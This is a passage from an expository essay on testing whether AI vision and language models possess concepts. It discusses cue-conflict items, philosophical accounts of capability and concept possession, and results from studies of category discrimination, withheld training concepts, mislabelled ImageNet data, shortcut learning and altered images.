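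A stripe detector and a model that guesses would both score about 50 per cent on the mixed test. If the conflicts fall equally on zebras and on other things, d′ is also zero for both. The tester therefore has to score ordinary and conflict items separately. A guesser gets about half of each right, while a stripe detector gets all the ordinary items right and all the conflict items wrong. Ten conflict items are usually enough to tell them apart, since a guesser would miss all ten only once in 1,024 tries.

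A model that only detects stripes can tell zebras from horses as easily as from teapots. Adding similar categories such as horses to a test therefore cannot replace conflict items such as striped sofas, which have stripes but aren't zebras. When a model can tell a concept from its close relatives but mistakes something very different for it, the tester should look for a feature that the two share.

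A score of 100 per cent on conflict items is weaker evidence that a model has the concept if the designers guessed the wrong cue. For example, a model that recognises zebras by the dry grass behind most of them would pass every test with striped sofas in living rooms, because those pictures contain no dry grass.

### Getting the right answer by doing something else

Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a general version of the problem in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries and gets nearly all of them right. He might have seen these vases before and memorised their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, which works because the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, Kevin reliably gives the right answers without being able to detect forgeries.

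Their own account adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. A model is able to do a task, they propose, if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use "tries" in a thin sense that implies nothing about a will: the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. To check this, a tester changes the input in two ways:

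1. Changes that matter to the task should change the output.
2. Changes that do not matter to the task should leave the output as it was.

If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to answer "57" to everything would fail on the first change. In the zebra test, replacing a zebra with a striped sofa should change the answer, and replacing a striped zebra foal with a spotted one should not. A model that only detects stripes would fail both times, because its answer would stay the same for the sofa and change for the foal.

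On this account, Harding and Sharadin would discard every output that is not directed at the task, whether right or wrong, and judge the model on the rest. A stripe detector that calls a striped sofa a zebra has succeeded at detecting stripes rather than failed at recognising a zebra, so a tester would discard that error along with the detector's correct answers about ordinary zebras. If very few outputs remain, Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim that the model has the ability.

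The account also makes it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. The model only needs to succeed reliably in *some* conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks each word. It can therefore have the ability and still keep making an error under one prompt. The tester has to vary the conditions widely and find none in which the model succeeds, and even then an untried prompt might work.

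Harding and Sharadin allow that using a shortcut can sometimes count as having the ability. If Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer for every possible vase, he could fairly be said to detect forgeries with it. A stripe detector doesn't meet this standard for zebras, because some zebras are spotted and some sofas are striped. A conservationist who uses one only on photographs from a single nature reserve could still reasonably say that it can recognise zebras there. But Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test could never distinguish two abilities that gave the same outputs in all conditions, which is the same difficulty Quine raised about hearts and kidneys.

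### Being wrong about a concept one has

A persistent error may not show that a concept is missing, even when the tester has ruled out slips and biases. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it is worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor tells him so, he is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

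Until his doctor corrects him, the patient in Burge's example makes an error that any tester would count as persistent. He would apply the word "arthritis" to an ailment in his own thigh or someone else's, however the tester put the question. Yet Burge says that the patient is thinking about arthritis and has a false belief about it.

Burge imagines the same man in a different community, where doctors also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints, and dictionaries define it that way. The man's body, experiences and habits of speech are the same up to the visit to the doctor, but there the word does not mean arthritis, and he has no beliefs about arthritis. Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how the people around him use words. Some opponents reply that the original patient has a private concept, under which his belief about his thigh is true. If they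 are right, his answers do show that he lacks *our* concept of arthritis, as the tester inferred.

Whether Burge's view extends to machines depends partly on what their internal states are for. A bare language model only has to continue a text in a likely way, so its states arguably represent words rather than the joints and rashes that the words are about. A chatbot built to advise patients has to keep track of their symptoms to do its job well. If it also changes its use of a word when people correct it, then it defers to others as Burge's patient does, and it might share the concept of arthritis even though it has no joints. The distinction is not sharp, since developers make chatbots by training language models further, and a model may have to keep track of things in the world to predict what people write about them.

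Burge's case suggests that testers should also correct the model once and then test it on new examples. If a model stops calling striped chairs zebras after being told that a striped sofa is not one, its error was more like the patient's than a stripe detector's. The tester should also try a false correction, such as "zebras with a foal don't count", because a model that accepts both corrections is just being compliant.

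Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, distinguishes two ways of having a concept. A person has a concept *nominally* if they have beliefs, desires or similar attitudes that involve it, even if they misunderstand it. A person has it *fully* if they understand it without errors or gaps. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis only nominally, which is consistent with a tester finding that the patient doesn't fully understand it.

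Bealer ties full possession of a concept to a reliable pattern in what seems true to a person considering a question. Suppose someone is unsure whether "polygon" covers all closed figures with straight sides or only those with five or more. If she fully understands the concept, and is intelligent and attentive enough, it will seem to her that a triangle can be a polygon if and only if it can be one. Bealer refines this account to allow for facts that nobody could discover by reflection, such as the chemical composition of water, and for concepts that require some knowledge of the world. He illustrates the latter with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who could not tell a beech from an elm. A person in that position does not fully possess either concept, and neither does someone who too often mistakes beeches for elms.

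Bealer does not say how frequent errors must be to rule out full possession, and he allows that full possession may come in degrees. His theory also concerns conscious seemings, and no test of a model's answers can establish that it has them. But given his distinction, a persistent error can be evidence against full possession, while leaving open whether the model has the concept in the weaker sense.

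### Combining a concept with other information

Many theorists also think that having a concept takes more than sorting examples. In *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) contrasts "intellectualist" theories, on which only creatures with language and other higher abilities have concepts, with "minimalist" theories, on which infants and animals can have them too. Even the minimalist theories require some ability to combine concepts as well as to discriminate.

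Combination is central to the account of concepts given by Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science. Fisher's *Distinctively Human* explains this idea using the concept of lavender. A person can use the concept in abstract reasoning, inferring from "lavender is a purple plant" that some plants are purple. The same concept also gives access to different kinds of stored information, such as how lavender looks and smells and how to pick it. Someone deciding whether to plant it by the front door can draw on all of these to imagine the result. Fisher argues that language models lack concepts because they have no senses or movements for a concept to connect to.

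Shea's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* is more cautious, treating "concept" as a theoretical term that can be defined more or less strictly. A strict definition might require all the connections that human thinking involves. A looser one might require only that a system can combine its representations freely, in which case young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would count as having concepts. Shea does not insist even on free combination. He also thinks it unsettled whether a language model that has learned from text how colours resemble one another could use that knowledge much as people use a mental image.

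A discrimination test measures none of this. A model could tell every zebra from every striped sofa and still be unable to infer that a zebra has lungs. Another model might wrongly reject spotted foals but reason well about zebras in general. To find out whether a model can combine the concept with others, testers have to ask it for inferences, though they can use sorting as a preliminary test.

Padmanabhan and colleagues chose 100 categories for which Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B had both answered all 20 questions correctly. They then gave the models a premise with an invented property, such as "all bears have the T9 hormone", and asked whether the bear in a picture had it. Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears", a lower one after "bears" and the lowest after "some bears". Four-year-old children and adults had shown the same order in an earlier experiment. Because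 the models had already identified the animals correctly, a failure here would have been hard to attribute to misreading the pictures.

### Other reasons for a recurring error

Four other causes can make a model fail repeatedly on items it would otherwise sort correctly. These causes affect the model's answers differently when the tester repeats the question, rewords it or replaces the item.

A recurring error can come from perception rather than a missing concept. Kevin may be able to recognise a forgery, but not in a badly lit room. Some perceptual errors never go away. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal arrows still looks longer to someone who has measured them, and nobody concludes that this person lacks the concept of length. To check whether a model's errors are perceptual, the tester can enlarge the picture or describe its contents in words and see if the errors stop.

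A recurring error can come from how a model interprets the question rather than from a missing concept. A model that answers "no" to every outline drawing of a zebra may be taking "Is there a zebra in this picture?" literally, since a drawing of a zebra is not a zebra. This kind of error disappears when the tester asks what the drawing depicts.

A recurring error can come from the answer format. A preference for "yes" or "no" can cause errors across many unrelated concepts, whereas a poor grasp of zebras would not. The scoring can also be wrong. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a programming task after an update. The model had only changed how it formatted its code, and the automatic scoring could not process the new format.

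Wrong labels in the answer key can make a correct model appear to repeat an error. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, scattered at random, a perfect model will be marked correct on every question in only about 82 per cent of 20-question sets (0.99²⁰). These apparent errors persist when the tester repeats or rewords the question, but disappear when the tester replaces the picture. If the people who made the key shared a misconception and labelled every okapi a zebra, the model will be marked wrong on every okapi it correctly identifies, even when the picture changes.

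| Result | What it supports | Rival explanations | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on ordinary items | The model can separate these exemplars from these contrast categories | Spurious feature; memorised items; a lucky bias | New items, close contrasts and cue-conflict items |
| Pass on cue-conflict items as well | The model does not depend on the cue in question | Another cue that nobody has varied | Conflicts with other cues; questions that call for inference |
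| Occasional error | Very little either way | Random choice of words; one unclear picture; one wrong label | Repeat, reword and replace the item |
| Persistent error | The model does not fully possess the concept, if the rivals fail; it may still have it in Bealer's nominal sense | Perception; instructions; answer format; labels wrong in the same way throughout | Larger pictures or verbal descriptions; other prompts; d′; a check of the key; one correction followed by new exemplars |

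## Image tests with many examples and ever closer categories

A tester who doesn't know which spurious feature a model might be using can still ask about many categories and choose contrast categories closer and closer to the target until the model fails. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this in their category test of January 2026. It is nearly a pure graded discrimination test, although only the contrast categories get closer in steps, not the photographs.

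### Ten models and 24,440 questions

The photographs came from THINGS, a collection that psychologists made for experiments on people. It covers 1,854 categories of object, with 10 to 20 photographs of each. The researchers used 1,222 of these categories and asked 20 questions on each, for a total of 24,440 pairs of picture and question.

Same-class contrasts came from the smallest class that contains the target, so a sparrow might be compared with a crow or an eagle. To choose similar contrasts, the researchers used SPoSE, a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. SPoSE describes each category by a list of numbers, and categories with similar lists count as similar. Its similarity scores rank pairs of objects in nearly the same order as people do (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means exactly the same order).

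The researchers drew the "similar" category at random, with probability proportional to similarity, so it wasn't always the nearest one. Because most objects closely resemble only a few others, some draws probably landed on fairly distant categories. A test that used only the nearest categories would therefore be harder.

The table gives the percentage of categories each model passed. A model again passed a category only if it was right for all five photographs. The last column gives the joint accuracy we would expect if failures on the four kinds of question were independent.

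| Model | Object present | Random contrast | Same class | Similar contrast | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.5 | 78.0 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.8 | 90.0 | 79.0 | 58.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 40.5 | 26.5 | 23.2 |
| SmolVLM | 80.1 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 36.4 |
| Idefics3-8B | 98.4 | 93.8 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 40.1 | 37.5 |
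| Molmo-7B | 85.0 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 71.6 | 52.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95.2 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 98.3 | 97.3 | 90.5 | 72.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.5 | 66.2 | 64.9 |

All ten are small models from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. All did worse with contrasts from the same class than with random ones, and worse still with similar ones. The drop from random to similar contrasts ranged from 20 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 51 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Random contrasts also understated the differences between models. LLaVA-1.6-7B was 7 points behind the best model on random contrasts and 37 behind on similar ones.

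Comparing the last two columns suggested that Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not simply lack a fixed set of categories. The same holds for the other nine models, whose joint accuracy is only 1 to 4 points above the independent figure.

The scores still don't separate slips from persistent errors. To tell them apart, a tester would have to count how many of the five photographs in each category the model got wrong.

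Failures on different kinds of question may overlap so little partly because of how the test assigns errors. If a model says there is a cougar in a picture of an aardvark, the error counts against "aardvark", although the model may instead have a poor grasp of cougars. Joint accuracy for aardvarks therefore mixes the model's hits on aardvarks with its false alarms about three other things. Testing the concept of an aardvark would mean asking the model whether there is an aardvark in pictures of anteaters and pigs. Some such answers already exist, since each category served as a contrast for two or three others on average. Regrouping the answers by the category named in the question would give a rough false-alarm rate for each concept.

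### Concepts withheld from training

Nobody knows which concepts these ten models lack, so nobody can check whether their errors correctly reveal the missing ones. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) built models whose missing concepts they knew in advance.

A vision-language model usually joins a vision part to a language part through an adapter, a small network that turns the vision part's output into input for the language part. Developers train the adapter on pictures paired with text. Gideoni and colleagues removed chosen concepts only from these pairs. The vision part was an image classifier that had already learned all the concepts as labels. The language part had also learned them, and in the larger models it could still answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" after the training.

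The researchers withheld zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes from the small models, which had 210 million parameters. They based the large models on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a design from 2023, added ten more concepts to the list, and withheld five from each of three models. LLaVA's usual vision component has learned from captions, so they replaced it with a classifier that had not. They tested every model on about 100 photographs of each concept and counted a caption as correct if it contained the concept's name.

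| Model | Concepts withheld | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model that picks the best of 1,000 texts | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The model that picks a text never has to write the word "zebra", so its failure suggests that the captioning models had a problem beyond a tendency not to write the word.

The wrong captions mostly named something similar. The large models called zebras giraffes, and in one case described "a black and white striped giraffe". They described umbrellas as kites, bananas as apples or peeled oranges, and a pizza as a large round pie. The striped giraffe is the reverse of what a stripe detector would produce, because the caption included the stripes but named the wrong animal.

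Withholding a concept completely was difficult. The researchers deleted every pair whose text named the concept, and every pair whose picture resembled it according to CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, in case a caption had called a zebra a giraffe. These filters removed at most 9 per cent of the data. But the researchers at first searched for "toothbrush" and not "tooth brush", so they missed about 20 pairs, which were enough for the large model to detect toothbrushes much more often. When they made the picture filter stricter, accuracy on the withheld concepts fell to around half. The 21.5 per cent in the table may therefore be partly due to leaked examples, although Gideoni and colleagues think the larger size could also have helped.

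A model could also score by guessing from the setting, since its description of a bathroom might mention a toothbrush whether or not the image shows one. To check this, the researchers asked the large models to name only the main object, in at most eight tokens. Accuracy was 19.6 per cent, so such guesses explain little of the result.

A tester who saw only the captions would find persistent errors and conclude that the model lacked the concept of a zebra. Whether that is correct depends on what a concept has to do. The vision part could sort zebras from other animals, and the language part could describe a zebra. If a concept has to give access to different kinds of stored information, as Shea holds, the model as a whole did lack something essential. But the remedy would be more captioned pictures, and a tester who assumed that the model had no information about zebras might waste effort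 training it on facts it already had.

Gideoni and colleagues go further, arguing that many failures of vision-language models come from a mismatch between pictures and language that larger models will not remove. The experiment with withheld concepts is weaker evidence for this claim, because the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters and did better than the small ones, and because developers of commercial models are unlikely to withhold concepts such as zebras from their captions.

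### When a naming error is a failure to see

When a patient with brain damage misnames a picture, clinicians use the error to infer what went wrong. Naming a picture requires recognising the object, retrieving its meaning and choosing a word, and *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes how the kind of error points to the stage that failed. Calling an umbrella a kite suggests a visual mistake, because the two have similar shapes. Saying "dog" for a cat suggests a problem with meaning, saying "mat" suggests a problem with the sounds of words, and giving no answer suggests that retrieval failed.

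The withheld concepts show that this inference can go wrong for a model. The vision part had learned to recognise umbrellas, so the kite errors came from the missing link to language, not from poor vision. To find out which stage failed, a tester has to test each stage separately.

The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how two of the university's researchers, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs, gave commercial AI models the tests a neurologist might use with a stroke patient. In late 2024, they ran 51 tests on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which have since been replaced. In some tests, the models had to make simple judgements, such as whether two lines were the same length. In others, they had to match unfamiliar shapes or name objects.

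The models named objects from outlines and silhouettes about as well as healthy adults, and sometimes better. They did badly at comparing lines, matching blobs and finding shapes behind other shapes. Clinicians normally consider a score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average a significant deficit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored that low on 18 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16.

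The tests with letters most clearly separated seeing from knowing. The models matched people at naming three letters side by side, but their accuracy dropped considerably when the letters overlapped. A model that can name an E by itself has whatever concept the task requires, so the drop must come from the overlap. Similarly, if a model misses zebras behind bushes, the tester can put horses and chairs there too. A model that misses all of them has trouble with hidden objects, while one that misses only the zebras may have trouble with zebras.

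Storrs told the University of Auckland that the models' pattern of strengths and weaknesses would be incredibly rare in a person. People who cannot make out simple shapes usually also have difficulty recognising objects. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that names objects well can also see where one line ends and another begins, though they could reasonably assume this of most people. Storrs suggests that the models' training data contain many object names but few captions that say exactly where a line is.

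Some of the tests had five items, which is enough for a quick check on a patient but gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. The researchers also used standard instructions rather than looking for the best wording for each model, so other wordings might have raised some scores.

### Reviewing every mistake by hand

Looking at the picture is another way to find out what an error means. ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, and it has been the standard test for image classifiers since 2012. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake that ViT-3B, a strong classifier at the time, appeared to make on 20,000 of the photographs. Earlier researchers had added extra labels to the photographs in this set that had more than one right answer.

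ViT-3B appeared to make 676 mistakes. A panel of five reviewers found that in 298 cases the model's answer was correct or arguable, or the label was at fault. One supposed mistake was calling an unbaked bagel a bagel when the label was "dough". The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four types.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled as a sundial |
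| Confusion with a similar category when the right one is not on the list | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled as a hamster |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view |
| Unusual example of its category | 7.9% | A stove labelled as a hamper |

Confusing similar categories is a failure with close contrasts, and mistaking unusual examples is a failure with atypical exemplars. The first kind was eight times as common, but this ratio doesn't measure how much harder close contrasts were, because it also depends on how many unusual examples the collection contains. The chinchilla is a poor test of any concept because ViT-3B could not have answered "chinchilla", and "hamster" may have been the best answer available to it.

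Most of the confusions between categories occurred only once or twice. The two most common, one of them between American chameleons and green lizards, occurred five times each. With about 20 photographs per category, five errors is roughly one in eight photographs of the two lizards. So even the most common confusions look more like occasional errors on a difficult distinction than like a missing concept.

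The mistakes were rare, but the panel judged about 41 per cent of them obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories. In one case, the model mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel. The ten training photographs most similar to the photograph of the hammer all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the test set stood that way. The model might make the same mistake with every upright hammer, but a tester would have to take more photographs of them to find out.

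### Labels that are wrong

The original ImageNet labels are still in wide use. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 photographs in the set researchers use for testing. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including 3.8 per cent where the photograph showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs had more than one correct label.

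With the new labels, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 (since replaced), from 71.0 to 77.0 for Qwen3-VL, and from 69.5 to 74.9 for Gemma 4. Some of the increase comes from accepting any of several correct labels. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, hardly changed, going from 91.3 to 91.4 per cent. On photographs with a single correct label that differed from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46 per cent of the time and EVA-02 36 per cent, although EVA-02 was well ahead wherever the original label was right. This is probably because EVA-02 learned the original labellers' habits along with the categories, so some of its errors matched the original labels and were scored as correct.

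Wrong labels may be more common in test sets with atypical examples. To estimate how common, Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which GPT-5.4 and an unrelated model gave the same answer. In a set of sketches, that answer differed from the label 13.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers checked the two models' shared answers on ordinary photographs, 4.7 per cent were wrong. They attribute the difference to wrong labels. This assumes that the models are as reliable on sketches as on photographs, which is doubtful because every model they tested did worse on drawings, toys and other imitations. Some of the disagreements could therefore be errors that the two models share.

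A wrong label usually makes a model look worse than it is, but it can also let a model pass when it should fail if the other options are only distantly related. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced, on 625 ImageNet photographs. Given four possible labels, GPT-4o chose the original one 99.6 per cent of the time when the other three were random, and 90.7 per cent when they were categories that EVA-02 tended to confuse with it. With all 1,000 categories to choose from, GPT-4o chose the original label 74.7 per cent of the time.

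For 55 of these photographs, the original label was wrong and none of the random options was right. GPT-4o chose the wrong label almost every time, presumably because it was the closest of the four, and this counted as correct under the original answer key. When Kisel and colleagues then offered the wrong label and the right one together, GPT-4o picked the right one 52 per cent of the time on the photographs with a single correct label.

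## Experiments that set a concept against a spurious feature

Ordinary photographs rarely show a concept without the features that usually accompany it, or those features without the concept, so experimenters have to make their own test items to find out which a model is using. They can change only the feature that determines the correct answer, or change an accompanying feature while keeping the deciding one fixed.

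### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks result from shortcuts. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. Animals also take shortcuts. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls, though they had seemed to be using its colour.

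In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the answer, so it had learned to go by position.

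Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position or indicated which rule the designers wanted. The network's structure influenced which one it learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned to rely on position. The choice of test also matters, because varying the size of the shapes would have exposed a network that counted pixels but not one that relied on position.

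Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. They also recommend tests that most current models struggle with. Using such tests saves effort, but researchers who choose items because models fail on them cannot use those items to estimate how often models fail in general.

### Eighteen invented classes

People can disagree about which features define a real concept. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by inventing 18 classes of picture. Each class combined a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon), a stroke (clean or fuzzy edges) and a layout (row, column or ring). Each had a nonsense name, such as "dax" for a row of ovals with clean edges.

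To make minimal pairs, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of background settings, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes, and drew each set in all 18 ways. Two pictures from the same set could therefore differ only in shape and whatever a change of shape unavoidably alters.

The study tested five image networks, all since replaced by stronger ones. Three had already learned from large collections of photographs, and two learned only from the invented classes. The four tests are based on conditions the philosopher Jerry Fodor set for concepts.

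| What the test asks | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the answers follow the features that define the class? | Ask for the class of every picture in the minimal pairs | About 98 per cent correct |
| Does the network represent "column" in the same way whatever the shapes are? | Train a probe for "column" on some classes and try it on others | Good when the probe had learned from many classes; about 75 per cent when it had learned from one class per feature |
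| Can one feature be removed without damaging the others? | Delete the information about layout, then check whether probes can still read shape and stroke | Mostly yes, though less reliably for probes trained on few classes |
| Does the network use these features to name the class? | Delete the information about layout, then check whether the system still tells a row of ovals from a column of ovals | All five failed, because they could still tell the classes apart |

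The last result may mean that the part of the system that outputs the class does not use the information the probes detect. Or the deletion may have been incomplete, since the method removed only the most prominent trace of each feature. Lovering and Pavlick could not tell which explanation was true.

They then added a spurious feature by giving each class its own colour in the training pictures. In the minimal pairs used for testing, colour no longer indicated the class. When 99 per cent of the training pictures had the matching colour, the three networks that had learned from photographs got about 75 per cent right, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. When all the training pictures had the matching colour, the networks classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the training pictures favoured either feature.

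Lovering and Pavlick do not treat the lower scores as proof that the networks lacked the concepts. The drop in accuracy shows that colour influenced the answers, but colour could also influence a program that stores explicit symbols for "oval" and "row". If nearly every dax in the training data was red, colour would count as evidence, and the program could make more mistakes too.

### People's mistakes on the same classes

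Lovering and Pavlick also gave the task to 150 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants saw three examples of each class, then assigned new pictures to the 18 classes, giving 1,500 answers in all. The majority answer matched the intended one only 63 per cent of the time.

People made systematic mistakes. They routinely confused "gix" with "gip", for example, because they had trouble telling a clean edge from a fuzzy one. If a model had made these errors, a tester might have concluded that it lacked the concepts. Lovering and Pavlick attribute people's errors to perception, and point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

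The figures are consistent with their explanation. Someone who saw every shape and layout correctly but could not see the edges would be right about half the time, so trouble with the edges could account for all the errors. The researchers did not check this by enlarging the pictures or telling people to look at the edges.

The comparison with cats is imperfect, though. A person who mistakes a cat for a skunk already knows what a cat is, while the participants had only three pictures of gips to learn from. If they could not see the edges, they may never have learned the difference between a gip and a gix, and in that sense they lacked the concept of a gip. But they surely knew what a fuzzy edge was. Their errors therefore show that they did not distinguish gips from gixes, but not whether they could have understood the difference.

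### Concept hacking

Real-world questions can also come in pairs with opposite answers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, most of which children develop early, such as understanding that a hidden object still exists. To find out whether the models were only matching familiar patterns, the researchers used a method they call concept hacking: for 45 of the questions, they kept the wording but replaced the picture with one that reversed the correct answer.

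One item shows a bridge stretching into the distance. The far end looks narrower, but someone who understands perspective knows the bridge stays the same width. In the altered version, the bridge actually narrows. The table lists each pattern of answers, the researchers' diagnosis, and a habit that could produce that pattern.

| Ordinary item | Altered item | Diagnosis | A possible habit with bridges |
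|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the knowledge | Judging the real width |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut | Saying that bridges keep their width, whatever the picture shows |
| Wrong | Right | The knowledge is missing | Taking the apparent width for the real one |
| Wrong | Wrong | The knowledge is missing | Misreading both pictures |

A model that treats apparent width as real width gets the altered item right by accident, so Li and colleagues give it no credit for that answer.

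A single pair is weak evidence about a model, because if there are two possible answers, a model that guesses will show each of the four patterns a quarter of the time. Even with all 45 pairs, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test gives only a rough estimate for each model.

Many models scored well on the ordinary items and below chance on the altered ones, and many others did the reverse. Most scored above chance on both but below people, and almost none did equally well on the two. The models that relied on shortcuts included many small, weak ones but also some of the largest and best, such as GPT-4o, a 2024 model since replaced. The models that lacked the knowledge also varied in size.

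Li and colleagues report that a model's susceptibility to the altered items had no simple relation to its size. This supports the claim that size alone did not solve the problem, but not their stronger conclusion that larger models show more deficits and shortcuts instead of better understanding.

A model can also get the ordinary item right and the altered one wrong without using a shortcut. It might answer "no" to every question about narrowing, or it might understand perspective but miss the clues to the bridge's real width. The picture has to include those clues, because without them a narrowing bridge can look exactly like a longer one with parallel sides.

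Describing the concept under test in the question also raised the models' average accuracy by more than 6 per cent on the full set of questions, so some of their errors came from not applying a concept they could apply when it was described.

### Inherited properties in sentences

In language, a researcher can build a minimal pair by changing one word. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) does this with 49,280 pairs of sentences about the properties of everyday things. For example, a model passes one pair if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin".

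The contrast categories ranged from distant to close. For the property of having stripes, the researchers compared a zebra with a bat (chosen at random), a horse (a close relative), a deer (which shares many properties) and a giraffe (whose name appears in similar contexts). GPT-J, the best of the 22 models, got all four comparisons right for 53 per cent of the combinations of concept and property, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing.

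The next experiment tested whether models would pass a property on to an invented animal. A person who knows that a wug is a robin can infer that a wug can fly. In the hardest versions, another sentence introduces a second invented animal as a distraction. The table gives the average accuracy of the 22 models on items about animals, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Test | Example, with the two options | Accuracy |
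|---|---|---|
| Known animal | A robin / penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented animal | A wug is a robin / penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 47.2% |

GPT-J did worst when the distraction came in between, scoring up to 26.2 percentage points below chance on items where it had already attributed the property to the right known animal. On a smaller sample, every version of GPT-3 also scored below chance. Newer models have long since replaced all of these.

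GPT-J scored below chance, so something was misleading it, probably the order of the sentences. A model that always favoured the most recently introduced animal would get every item right when the distraction came first and every item wrong when it came in between. GPT-J's persistent errors are therefore poor evidence that it lacked the concept of a robin. The same habit would have inflated its score when the distraction came first.

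The test also produced false passes. Even when a model preferred "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", it got the matching wug item right 41 per cent of the time, which it could not have done by applying correct knowledge about robins. Misra and colleagues did not test people, and they acknowledge that people might be distracted too.

### Altered pictures of familiar things

The models that missed an animal's extra leg in *Vision Language Models are Biased* might have lacked the concept of a leg, been unable to count, or not tried to count. Other results in the paper help distinguish between these explanations.

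The researchers altered seven kinds of picture, for example by adding a stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a piece from a chessboard. They tested five models, all from 2025 and since replaced. All five scored 100 per cent when first asked to identify and count the parts in unaltered pictures. They averaged 17 per cent on the altered pictures, and about three quarters of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered versions. The table compares them with GPT-5, a later 2025 model that is also out of date.

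| Altered picture | Average of the five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards with an extra or missing line | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 18.2% |

The five models weren't guessing on the optical illusions, although their overall score looks as if they were. They were right on 78 per cent of the original illusions and 24 per cent of the altered ones, where two circles that famously look different really were different. Reciting the well-known answer would produce this pattern, much as a stripe detector scores 50 per cent on a test where half the items are cue-conflict items.

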